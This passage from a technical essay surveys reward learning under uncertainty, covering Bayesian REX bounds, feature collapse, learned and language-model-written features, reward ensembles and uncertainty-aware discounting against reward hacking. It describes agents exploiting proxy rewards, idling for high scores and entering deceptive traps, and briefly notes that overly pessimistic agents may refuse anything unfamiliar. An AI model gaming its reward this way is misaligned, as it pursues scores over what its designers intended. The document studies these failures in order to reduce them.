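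In Seaquest there was no warning. Nearly all the sampled rewards gave a very high value to doing nothing, and the 5th percentile for doing nothing was more than 30 times policy D's. Adding a single ranked segment of idle play lowered that percentile to −578, but someone had to suspect idleness before they would know to add it.

Game length distorts the comparison even between human players. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired got a higher 5th percentile (39.0) than one who shot every other column of aliens (25.9), because the hiding player survived longer. Over the first 600 steps alone, the player who shot aliens had the higher 5th percentile.

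Training against the posterior distorts the bound too. Brown and colleagues compared three Beam Rider agents over 2,000 steps each. One had learned to dodge left and right between the enemies' firing lanes, and the bound correctly ranked it last. But the agent trained on Bayesian REX's reward had a 5th-percentile bound of 38.1 and scored 649 in the game, while an agent trained on the game score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135. The bound is therefore a poor basis for choosing between an agent that optimised the inferred reward and one that did not.

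The test did identify the weak Enduro agent. Under the posterior, the agent trained on the most probable reward had a mean return of 395, below policy D's 526, and its true score was also lower (134 against 200). The posterior did better overall than Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a posterior by switching off random parts of the last layer. Dropout gave a policy that does nothing a 5th-percentile return of 3,912 in Breakout and 10,479 in Seaquest.

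### Uncertainty that the frozen layers hide

A last-layer posterior treats the features as known. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation, since the features themselves are learned from limited data. If an encoder gives lava and grass the same 64 numbers, every sampled reward gives them the same value, however many samples are drawn. An encoder trained from a different random start might have distinguished them, but the posterior doesn't account for that possibility. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds assume good pre-training, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

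One response is to infer a posterior over more of the network than the last layer. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) did this for a reward model, which in language model training is a network that learns from comparisons to score responses. They applied a Laplace approximation to small adapter matrices inside the language model as well as to the last layer. The approximation measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights and uses that curvature to define a normal distribution over the weights, which is wide where the loss is flat.

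In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled comparisons to train a reward model with 70 million. The small model then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With enough responses to choose from, its picks scored lower under the large model. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty reduced this decline considerably. The result supports the direction of the uncertainty estimates but not their exact size, because the researchers could choose the strength of the penalty.

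*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes both the features and the last-layer weights random, and reports less over-optimisation than strong baselines. The random features represent ambiguity in people's preferences. The language model that produces the features still has a single set of fitted weights, so the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about what that model failed to encode.

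### How well calibrated are the later methods?

Recent work still uses this construction. In robotics, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) learns features first, then samples from a posterior over linear weights given people's choices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also assumes a reward that is linear in its features, which may be hand-crafted, learned or extracted from a language model. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply a Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 weights in a reward model's last layer and use the resulting uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask for. They call this uncertainty calibrated. Their evidence includes a 44% lower error than a rival method on a two-dimensional test function. This shows that the uncertainty helps to choose questions,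 but it doesn't show whether a 90% interval contains the truth 90% of the time.

*RewardUQ* (2026) measured calibration directly, comparing a Bayesian last layer with ensembles and dropout on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. All the methods learned from comparisons. For the two models examined most closely, the average gap between the predicted preference probability and the actual frequency was below 0.1 for every method. The actual frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 0.01 on average.

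These are good numbers, with several qualifications:

- *RewardUQ* chose each method's settings partly by their calibration on validation data, so reasonable calibration was a condition of entry.
- The second measure never penalises a bound for being too wide. A model that gave every preference a probability between 0 and 1 would get a perfect score. A separate ranking score, which rewards confident correct predictions, offsets this to some extent.
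- The last layer's intervals extended only half a standard deviation to each side. To save computation, the formula also dropped a factor of at most one quarter from the curvature, which at least halves the standard deviation wherever data outweigh the prior. The results therefore concern a rescaled interval, not the posterior's own 95% range.
- The test responses were ordinary ones. *RewardUQ* did not train any agent against the reward models, so its figures do not cover reward hacking.

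The quality of the features mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it depended heavily on a starting network already trained on about 26 million comparisons. When it started from a general-purpose language model, it did worse than methods that adjusted the whole network.

A cautious agent can be very sensitive to these errors. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that, for a bell-shaped posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, one principled pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2c), where c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With μ = 2 and c = 0.1, a response scores 0.75 if σ is 0.5 and −3 if σ is 1, so a twofold error in σ changes whether the agent seeks or avoids the response. They also point out that the usual training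 labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically, which makes calibration worse. They recommend labels that keep the annotator's confidence, but the paper is purely theoretical and does not test this.

### The same construction with a designed reward

None of these methods uses a designed reward as evidence, but the last-layer construction fits IRD well. Once the encoder is frozen, the true reward is linear in the features, as the original formula assumes. A program could therefore run Sample-Z with the encoder's features in place of hand-made ones. For each agent, it would average the encoded feature counts over the agent's runs; Φ̃ is this average for the agent trained on the designer's proxy. With 1,000 alternative proxies, scoring 100,000 samples of w takes about 6 × 10^9 multiplications. A laptop can do that quickly, so training the 1,001 agents remains the slow part.

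The posterior would also be wide. Choosing one of 1,001 proxies conveys at most 10 bits of information, while a full ranking of 12 demonstrations can convey up to 29. Ten bits would leave much uncertainty about 64 weights, so an agent that planned on the 5th percentile might refuse almost anything unfamiliar.

Using the proxy to rank a set of trajectories, and then running Bayesian REX unchanged on this extra evidence, would make it harder to infer the intended reward, because this would treat the designer's oversights as preferences. In the earlier example with greenness and heat, a lava trajectory would rank above a grass one.

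The encoder's four self-supervised tasks need no reward, so they could also use unlabelled frames from the new environment. But these tasks were not enough in Enduro and Beam Rider, and the fifth task needs a ranking. If that ranking comes from the proxy, even just for training trajectories, the encoder will tend to keep what the proxy measures and may discard what the designer forgot.

The percentile test would also need to change. In the Atari experiments it scored total returns, so long idle runs could look valuable. An IRD version could instead use the agent trained on the proxy as its reference policy and compute the 5th percentile of w · (Φ − Φ̃) over runs of equal length. When the test flagged a new behaviour, the designer could say whether it was better or worse than the reference. The program would then multiply that comparison into the likelihood, as evidence additional to the designed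 reward.

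## Learning features that still register unforeseen hazards

IRD can flag lava only if lava's features differ from those of familiar terrain. A network trained in environments without lava may learn features that omit this difference, even if the robot's sensors respond strongly to lava.

Suppose a robot has two sensors, and the second always reads 0 in training. A target reads (1, 0). Lava, which is absent from training, would read (1, 5). An encoder that keeps only the first reading maps both to 1, so every reward function in the posterior gives lava the same score as the target. Because the posterior has no uncertainty about the difference, even a worst-case planner will drive into lava as if it were a target.

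An encoder that keeps both sensors gives the target a score of w₁ and lava a score of w₁ + 5w₂. The second sensor never changes in training, so w₂ keeps its prior, as the weight on heat did in the earlier example. Lava's score minus the target's is 5w₂, so the standard deviation of this difference is five times the prior's. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 5th percentile of the difference is −8.2, which should keep a pessimistic agent away from lava.

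Ordinary training does not push the encoder to keep information from the second sensor. In a network's first layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and here that input is always 0. The weight therefore keeps its initial random value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. A leftover random weight is a weak safeguard. If the encoder outputs the single number x₁ + 0.1x₂, the target scores 1 and lava scores 1.5. An agent that infers that the reward rises in proportion to this number will be confident that lava is worth 1.5 times as much as the target.

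### Collapsed features and oversensitive ones

Research on image classifiers calls this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that if an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, any density computed from those features is the same for both. No other uncertainty estimate that depends only on the features can distinguish them either. A better last layer doesn't solve the problem. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses a Gaussian process last layer that becomes less certain as features move away from the training data, but reports that the features beneath it can still collapse.

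That paper's remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Suppose a layer outputs x + g(x), where g changes at most half as much as x does. Two inputs that are 5 apart will then be between 2.5 and 7.5 apart after the layer, so they cannot merge. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such layers the distance could be anything from 0.005 to 288. The guarantee also cannot hold for all possible inputs if the encoder compresses them. The Atari encoder in Bayesian REX turned 28,224 pixel values into 64 numbers, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same output.

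Stretching distances too much causes the opposite problem. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that an encoder that expands distances makes small changes in the input look drastic. Keeping every pixel as a feature has a similar effect on a cautious agent. Suppose each pixel in an 84 × 84 image has a brightness from 0 to 1 and an independent reward weight with standard deviation σ. If a passing cloud darkens the whole scene by 0.05, the resulting change in reward has a standard deviation of 4.2σ. If a live wire appears and changes 30 pixels by 0.5 each, the standard deviation is only 2.7σ, so the agent would treat the cloud as a greater risk than the wire.

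A fair test of learned features therefore needs new but harmless things as well as hazards. An agent that stops whenever the light changes will also avoid lava, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only lava cells.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that features built to preserve distances can discard useful information or react too strongly, depending on the distance measure. As an alternative, it describes training features to retain as much information about the input as possible. Contrastive learning does this by training a network to match related views of the same data. But this information is measured over the training data, where a sensor that always reads 0 contributes zero bits. Reconstruction can also miss the sensor, because a network can reproduce its reading perfectly by always outputting 0. The self-supervised tasks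 in Bayesian REX would miss it too. None of these objectives uses evidence about the reward, so they fit IRD as well as any other method, but they need data in which the hazard's features vary.

A missing feature does a different kind of damage if it varies in training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a robot learned from comparisons how to feed a patient with a spoon. When its observations left out the number of food particles, the learned reward put too much weight on the remaining features. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth without making sure the food stayed on it. A person watching this can see the problem and might be able to teach the missing feature.

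### Features that people teach

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed a type of human input for this purpose, the feature trace. A person guides a robot arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The method, FERL, then works as follows:

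1. Pair up the states in each trace. Each earlier state should have a higher feature value than each later one.
2. Pair up the starts of different traces, and likewise the ends. Each pair should have equal values.
3. Train a small network φ on the raw state to predict these orderings, using the usual formula for comparisons with φ in place of the reward.
4. Add φ to the list of features and infer its weight from corrections or demonstrations.

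A trace provides many labels for little effort. The traces averaged 31 states, or 465 ordered pairs each, so ten traces yield about 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs.

The extended study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), tested six features on a seven-joint arm. The raw state included 27 numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and nearby objects. Simple features, such as distance from the table, needed only four traces. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more, and the learned version had the right general shape but lacked the detail. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the inputs were correlated, so Bobu and colleagues trained on one or the other.

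They compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL, which learns a reward network from demonstrations. In three tasks where the robot lacked one feature, FERL's reward was closer to the true reward at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL was also given the known features and had more data points. FERL's reward also produced better trajectories (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

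FERL did less well when a person had to teach all the features from scratch. With expert traces, its rewards were still more accurate overall than deep IRL's, but the two methods produced equally good trajectories for a reward that depended only on height above the table. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Using their features, FERL beat deep IRL when only one feature was missing, but not reliably when the reward combined several of the taught features. The comparison favored deep IRL, which used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

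FERL also has a way to notice that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues reinterpret β, usually a fixed measure of how reliable the person is, as a measure of how well the features explain a correction. The robot compares the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed the known features in the same way. The estimate of β is proportional to

1 / ( ‖actual push‖² − ‖efficient push‖² ).

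If the squared pushes are 1.1 and 1, the result is 10. If they are 4 and 1, the result is 0.33, which suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot has no feature for. When the result is below a set threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly uses corrections to find which existing features became wrong after objects moved, and assumes that people correct one feature at a time.

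This alarm would not go off for a designed reward that simply omits lava. In the two-route example, a designer who dislikes grass would choose the road proxy, and the grass feature fully explains that choice, so nothing suggests that another feature is missing. To reveal the missing feature, someone has to see the robot approach lava and push it away, by which time the hazard is no longer unforeseen.

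### Features selected from expert trajectories

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) selects features without a human teacher, using expert demonstrations recorded as sequences of states. The candidate features are the state variables and products of up to three variables. The program estimates each expert trajectory's probability from how often the experts visited similar states, then keeps the features that correlate most strongly with the logarithm of that probability. Maximum-entropy IRL then sets the weights.

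The resulting rewards are very small. Those for four simulated walking and running robots had between 10 and 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the adversarial networks in the same study. Agents trained on them did better than agents trained with two adversarial methods:

| Robot | Selected features | Best adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,236 | −389 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
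| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |

For HalfCheetah, the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one over 150 trajectories.

For unforeseen hazards, this kind of selection is worse than random choice. A feature that never varies on the expert trajectories cannot correlate with anything, so the program would always discard the second sensor in the earlier example. Baimukashev and colleagues add some trajectories from a partly trained agent, labelled as improbable. These could lead the program to keep a hazard feature, but only if the agent had run into the hazard.

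### Features written by language models

A language model can write a feature for something that no demonstration contains. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) gives a vision-language model the environment's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. The model writes feature functions in Python, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers their weights from five demonstrations while training an agent. The program then compares the agent's feature counts with the demonstrator's and returns both sets of counts to the model, which revises the code.

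Chen and colleagues tested this on nine simulated robot tasks. They compared ELEMENTAL with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward function from text. ELEMENTAL did better on eight of the tasks, by 42.3% on average, but that average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced a reward that would run. IRL without the written features failed on most tasks. The revision step also raised the success score for opening a cabinet with a robot arm from 0.00 to 0.36.

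The paper also reports 41.3% better generalisation, averaged over a task with a four-legged robot and three variants of it. The variants reversed the order of the sensor readings, lowered gravity or asked the robot to run backwards, and they average 47% on their own. They are real changes to the task, but none introduces a new object or danger.

Even if the model wrote a lava feature for a training environment without lava, the demonstrator's and agent's counts would both be zero, so comparing them would show no discrepancy. The weight's gradient is the difference between these counts, so it would also be zero. ELEMENTAL starts each of n weights at 1/n, and later rescaling cannot change the sign. With ten features, the lava weight would start at 0.1 and stay positive. Unless the model had written the feature as a penalty, the finished reward would increase when the robot touched lava. A posterior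 over the weights would at least have shown that the lava weight was arbitrary.

Another advantage of code is that a person can read it, though this takes some care. *GRACE* prints a reward that a language model wrote for Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, from expert trajectories. A comment describes a "strong bonus" when either of the first two state variables is negative, but the next line adds twice the smaller of zero and the variable, which is a penalty. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the code gives slightly more reward to the values that the comments describe as wrong. Several other terms penalise large values of a variable simply because they were typical of the learner. Such features are statistical, like those that Baimukashev and colleagues select, and do not encode the concept of a hazard.

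Human language supplies more of that concept. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which learns from demonstrations and verbal corrections. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop to the list of features, generalises this to distance from electronics, and then removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. IRL then fits the feature weights to demonstrations.

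One of its tests is a 9 × 9 grid, also called LavaLand, with a swamp and lava to avoid and a harmless meadow. The experimenters tested seven kinds of mistake in the feature list across this grid and a kitchen version, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (optimal). When the list needed only generalising, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 0.59. When the list needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE scored 0.69. Twelve people also gave five corrections in a row to a simulated arm, and rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006).

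Generalising is the most promising of these edits for unforeseen hazards, because a remark about a laptop can also protect a phone that nobody has mentioned. Removing features works against IRD, because once the bowl's feature is gone, the reward can no longer represent uncertainty about the bowl.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) takes a softer approach to irrelevant inputs. It learns from demonstrations paired with instructions. A language model marks which of 19 state variables matter for an instruction, and training penalises the reward network if perturbing any of the others changes its output. A baseline that used the instruction only as an extra input to the network needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. Setting the unmarked variables to zero instead worked poorly when the language model's marks were wrong. The language model marked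 all the relevant variables when instructions were clear, but missed about 12% when instructions were vague and it had to clarify them first.

Masking would stop the agent from overreacting when a cloud passes, provided the language model marks brightness as irrelevant. But if the model marks the second sensor as irrelevant, the penalty trains the reward to ignore that sensor. This recreates the collapse from the two-sensor example, and the agent will be unjustifiably confident about lava.

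None of these methods takes a designed reward as evidence. Their tests also stop short of a hazard that nobody has pointed out:

| Method | Evidence | Most relevant change at test time |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | Feature traces, then corrections or demonstrations | A laptop in a new position |
| Automatic selection | Demonstrations | New starting states |
| ELEMENTAL | Demonstrations and a task description | Lower gravity, reordered sensors, running backwards |
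| Masked IRL | Demonstrations and instructions | New preferences and object layouts |
| FLEX | Corrections in words and demonstrations | New objects after each correction |

### Does broad pre-training solve the problem?

Pre-training may help because the encoder can learn its features from data that includes lava. A vision model trained on internet images has almost certainly processed pictures of lava, and its features probably separate lava from grass. A language model's training text also contains many descriptions of lava as dangerous. An engineer could freeze such a model, infer a last-layer posterior on top of it, and so avoid the collapse in the two-sensor example.

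*CREStE* (2025) uses such features for robot navigation. It distils the features of visual foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad image collections, into a bird's-eye map of the robot's surroundings. It then learns a reward over this map from demonstrations and from counterfactual routes that people supply for difficult scenes. The robot navigated routes of about a kilometre in six urban environments. The method did not need a large robot data set to learn its features, but people still indicated which parts of a difficult scene mattered.

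Results for rewards in new scenes are mixed. *RoboScape-R* (2025) trained robot policies with several kinds of reward and tested them in a scene they had not trained on. A reward based on similarity between embeddings did worse there than both a hand-written rule and a reward from a world model, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe next. The paper attributes the world model's success to its massive training data.

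*GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer a person's intent from demonstrations. It then matches each unfamiliar state to a training state that is equivalent for that intent, and uses the reward learned there. Across four table-top tasks and more than 50 unseen objects, this chose the better behaviour more often than matching by features from DINO or BERT, which are widely used pre-trained vision and language models. The result suggests that similarity can mislead because, although DINO and BERT features may well represent what matters about an object, their overall similarity scores mix it with everything else about it.

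GIFT also shows how a method can merge features that a pre-trained model had distinguished. GIFT does not abstain when it is uncertain, so it would have to match lava to a familiar terrain, perhaps a path or a lawn. It would then give lava that terrain's reward, with no sign that the match was poor.

A confidence estimate helps only if it concerns the intended reward. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) predicts rewards from the features of a vision foundation model and can report low confidence, for example when something blocks the camera's view. It learns to predict the analytical reward written for each simulated task. Of these methods, it comes closest to using a designed reward, but it treats the written function as the truth. If that function omits lava, an accurate prediction will too, and the network may be quite confident in it.

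The main reply to the pre-training argument is that the prior over rewards may give no weight to a feature that the representation contains. For example, suppose a pre-trained encoder outputs 768 numbers and an engineer has too little data to fit 768 reward weights, so she keeps only the 20 directions along which the training frames vary most. Those frames contain no lava, so a direction that separates lava from everything else may hardly vary across them, and she would discard it. The collapse then happens after the encoder rather than in it. A prior that limits rewards to a written list of features has the same effect. Linear rewards over colour values had the same kind of gap.

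Keeping all 768 directions with equal prior variance avoids this but makes the agent oversensitive again. If dusk moves the embedding by 4 units and a live wire moves it by 2 in another direction, dusk looks twice as dangerous as the wire.

Language models might be better used to set the width of each feature's prior than to produce a mask. In the example, a model could assign a standard deviation of 0.1 to weights on lighting and 2 to weights on electrical hazards. The spread would be 0.4 for dusk and 4 for the wire. A mistaken width would only weaken the warning, which a mistaken mask would remove. This approach requires features that a language model can identify by name, and it usually can't do that for the directions of an embedding. It would also rely on the model's common sense, which the FLEX paper describes as dependable for widely held preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive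 ones.

Even a well-chosen prior would not protect against some hazards, because the robot's inputs don't register them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of cleanliness, which a robot cannot compute from the positions of objects. It also recommends independent checks on the outcomes of rewards from pre-trained models, since a reward that is accurate on recorded data may fail once an agent optimises it and reaches new states. Pre-training probably solves the narrow problem of an encoder that has never processed lava, but whether the agent then becomes cautious depends on the prior.

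## Reading uncertainty from disagreement between reward networks

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without frozen features or a special objective. An engineer trains K reward networks on the same evidence and treats each one as a plausible true reward. If every network scores grass near −1, the agent can be fairly sure about the reward for grass. If their scores for lava range from −3 to +2, the agent has reason to be careful about lava.

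*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the members share an architecture and a training set. They differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the data. Engineers sometimes also give each member a different random sample of the data. This helps represent noise in the evidence, but it doesn't help represent uncertainty about lava if the training environment has none, because no sample contains any.

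The method works with any evidence that can supply a training loss. With comparisons, each network learns to predict which trajectory the person preferred. With a designed reward, an engineer could train every network to reproduce the designer's reward values on training states, so that the networks disagree only about how to extend those values to other states. She could instead train them on the IRD likelihood with stored agents, as could be done with MAVRL. The second option is closer to IRD, but none of the experiments below uses it.

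### When an ensemble matches the posterior

In one simple case, each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior. This holds when the reward is linear in the features, the evidence is a set of noise-free reward values, training is plain gradient descent, and the engineer draws the starting weights from the prior. Gradient descent then changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain and does not move them in any other direction.

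Starting weights are usually chosen to make training stable, without regard to any prior over rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that if the starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. In the two-sensor example, the difference in reward between lava and a target had a standard deviation of 5 with τ = 1. An ensemble with α = 0.1 would give 0.5, which understates the variance a hundredfold. If training also penalises large weights, every member ends with a weight of zero on the second sensor, and the members no longer disagree about lava.

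Deep networks have no such exact case. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets an ensemble as an approximation that replaces the posterior with a few equal spikes, one at each local optimum that training found. The spikes have no width, and a better approximation adds some uncertainty back. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) accurately describes the members as samples from the distribution of possible trained models, but this distribution depends on the optimiser as well as the evidence.

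*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared ensembles with exact Bayesian inference on inputs unlike the training data. Exact inference gave these inputs a higher variance, even after controlling for observation noise. Ensembles showed no corresponding increase after controlling for a single network's uncertainty. The paper concludes that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples. This is a problem for IRD because the agent needs the variance most when inputs are unfamiliar.

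### Agreement on a wrong answer

Members of an ensemble share their architecture, data and training procedure, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 90% of the variance in their errors is common to all of them. Their disagreement then reflects only the other 10%, so the standard deviation across the ensemble is less than a third of the standard deviation of the errors. Training a hundred more networks would make the estimate of that 10% more precise but would give no information about the shared 90%.

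*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. It also notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. The members therefore won't necessarily disagree about an input just because it is new.

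*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this kind of agreement in networks that process graphs. When a shift in the inputs increased errors, the members still agreed, and the ensemble improved the predictions' likelihood score by less than 3%. The problem varies between domains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that language reward models with identical training disagree noticeably.

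Disagreement between the networks about lava therefore shows that the training evidence allows different answers, but agreement does not show that the evidence settles the matter. The networks may all have extrapolated in the same way, and the scores alone cannot rule this out.

### Turning K scores into one

An agent needs a single number for each behaviour. Four rules are common, where r₁ to r_K are the members' scores, r̄ is their mean and s² is their variance:

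| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ |
| Minimum | the lowest rᵢ |
| Variance penalty | r̄ − λ · s² |
| Entropic | −b · log( mean of exp(−rᵢ/b) ) |

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic rule from a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses weights on the K members to minimize their weighted average score plus a penalty, which is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. This sum is smallest when each member's weight is proportional to exp(−rᵢ/b), and its minimum equals the entropic formula.

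The other rules follow from it. As b grows very large, the adversary moves the weights less and less, and the result approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary can move them freely, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores are Gaussian, the result is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b), the same formula as for a Gaussian last-layer posterior.

Suppose eight members score a behaviour at 2 and two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the variance, with K − 1 as the divisor, is 1.6.

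| b | Entropic rule | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

At b = 1, the adversary moves 83% of the weight onto the two low members. This lowers the average to −0.50, and adding the penalty of 0.93 gives 0.43. The variance formula gives a higher value because it does not include the shape of the distribution, which has a long tail on the low side.

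At b = 0.25 the variance formula errs in the other direction, giving −1.80, which is lower than any member's score. An agent using it would prefer a second behaviour that all ten members score at −1.5, even though every member scores the first behaviour higher. The entropic rule avoids this because its value is always between the minimum and the mean. An engineer who prefers the variance formula could limit this error by replacing any value below the minimum with the minimum.

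Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, since a single low outlier can dominate the entropic estimate when b is small. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members and normally distributed scores.

The minimum has a different weakness. Training more networks tends to lower it, which makes the agent more cautious even though nobody has learned anything new about the reward. If the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below.

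All the pessimistic rules also need a common zero point, as worst-case planning did in Lavaland. Suppose network A scores the road at 0 and the lawn at 1, while network B scores the road at 6 and the lawn at 5, so they disagree about which is better. The minimum is 0 for the road and 1 for the lawn, so the agent drives over the lawn. B has no influence because its scores happen to be larger. Subtracting each network's road score from all of its scores sets the road to 0 for both and gives the lawn +1 from A and −1 from B. The minimum is then 0 for the road and −1 for the lawn, so the agent stays on the road.

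Bayes' rule alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard way of averaging over an uncertain reward gives b · log(mean of exp(rᵢ/b)), which is always at least the mean. In the example with b = 1, it gives 1.79. The reason to use a lower value is that an agent searching for high scores will tend to find behaviours that the networks overrate, so the errors it meets are not a fair sample.

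### Disagreement as a way to choose questions

The early tests in control tasks used disagreement to decide what to ask a person. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. Its evidence is a set of labels, in which a user marks each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. (In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward played the user.) It works as follows:

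1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour.
2. Train four reward classifiers on the labels collected so far, differing only in their random seeds.
3. Use the environment model to construct four imaginary trajectories. One maximises the classifiers' disagreement, one maximises the predicted reward, one minimises it, and one is as unlike the labelled data as possible.
4. Ask the user to label them, and return to step 2.

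Once the user is satisfied, the agent plans with the average of the four classifiers and no longer uses their disagreement, so ReQueST does not test pessimism.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started its test in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used queries only about trajectories from the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Queries about disagreement were the only one of the four kinds whose removal reduced performance here.

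The image-based test was Car Racing, a video game seen from above in 64 × 64 colour images. The classifiers took compressed versions of these images as input. ReQueST again beat the methods that used only real trajectories, but removing the reward-minimising queries reduced its performance the most. These queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, providing otherwise rare examples of unsafe states. The disagreement queries showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. Reddy and colleagues suggest that disagreement is useful where a program can estimate uncertainty accurately, which seems to have been harder with images.

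The car also started from the same kinds of state in training and testing, so this experiment did not involve an unfamiliar hazard. The navigation task did, but the experimenters let the program ask about any position on the map, including the trap. An environment model that has never processed data containing lava is unlikely to generate a trajectory that crosses it.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with real people. An agent with a first-person camera had to eat three apples, in one version without falling off the edge of the arena. Contractors spent 160 hours safely exploring the arena, which supplied the data for the environment model, and another 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of a video was. The trained agent typically ate two apples. Across training, it had 3 to 20 times fewer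 unsafe incidents than a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

This is good evidence that people can teach a reward from pixels with a practical amount of effort. It isn't evidence about ensembles, because Rahtz and colleagues used a single reward network and chose queries only by whether the predicted reward was high or low. They also added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating an apple, so the agent's reward was partly designed, and they treated that part as correct.

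### Discounting uncertain rewards

A more recent method acts on the disagreement itself. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five networks and collects reward estimates from three simulated annotators. The networks estimate Q-values, not rewards, so their disagreement mixes doubt about the reward with doubt about what happens next. With the settings in the paper, the score of an action is

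mean Q-value / ( 1 + σ_networks + σ_annotators ),

where the two σ terms are standard deviations. The environment supplies a deceptive reward, which plays the part of a designed reward. The method never infers what its designer meant; it only reduces the influence of rewards that look unreliable.

The main tests use gridworlds with a goal worth 10 and one to three traps that pay 4 under the deceptive reward but count as failures. In the 10 × 10 grid, an ordinary deep Q-network visited traps 4,290 times over the last 100 episodes. Three conservative methods, called CQL, CPO and TRPO, did no better. Reward discounting reduced the visits to 274, a fall of 93.6%. (Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid and period. The percentage is similar, but the counts are irreconcilable.)

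An ablation in a smaller setting separates the ingredients:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty measured, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
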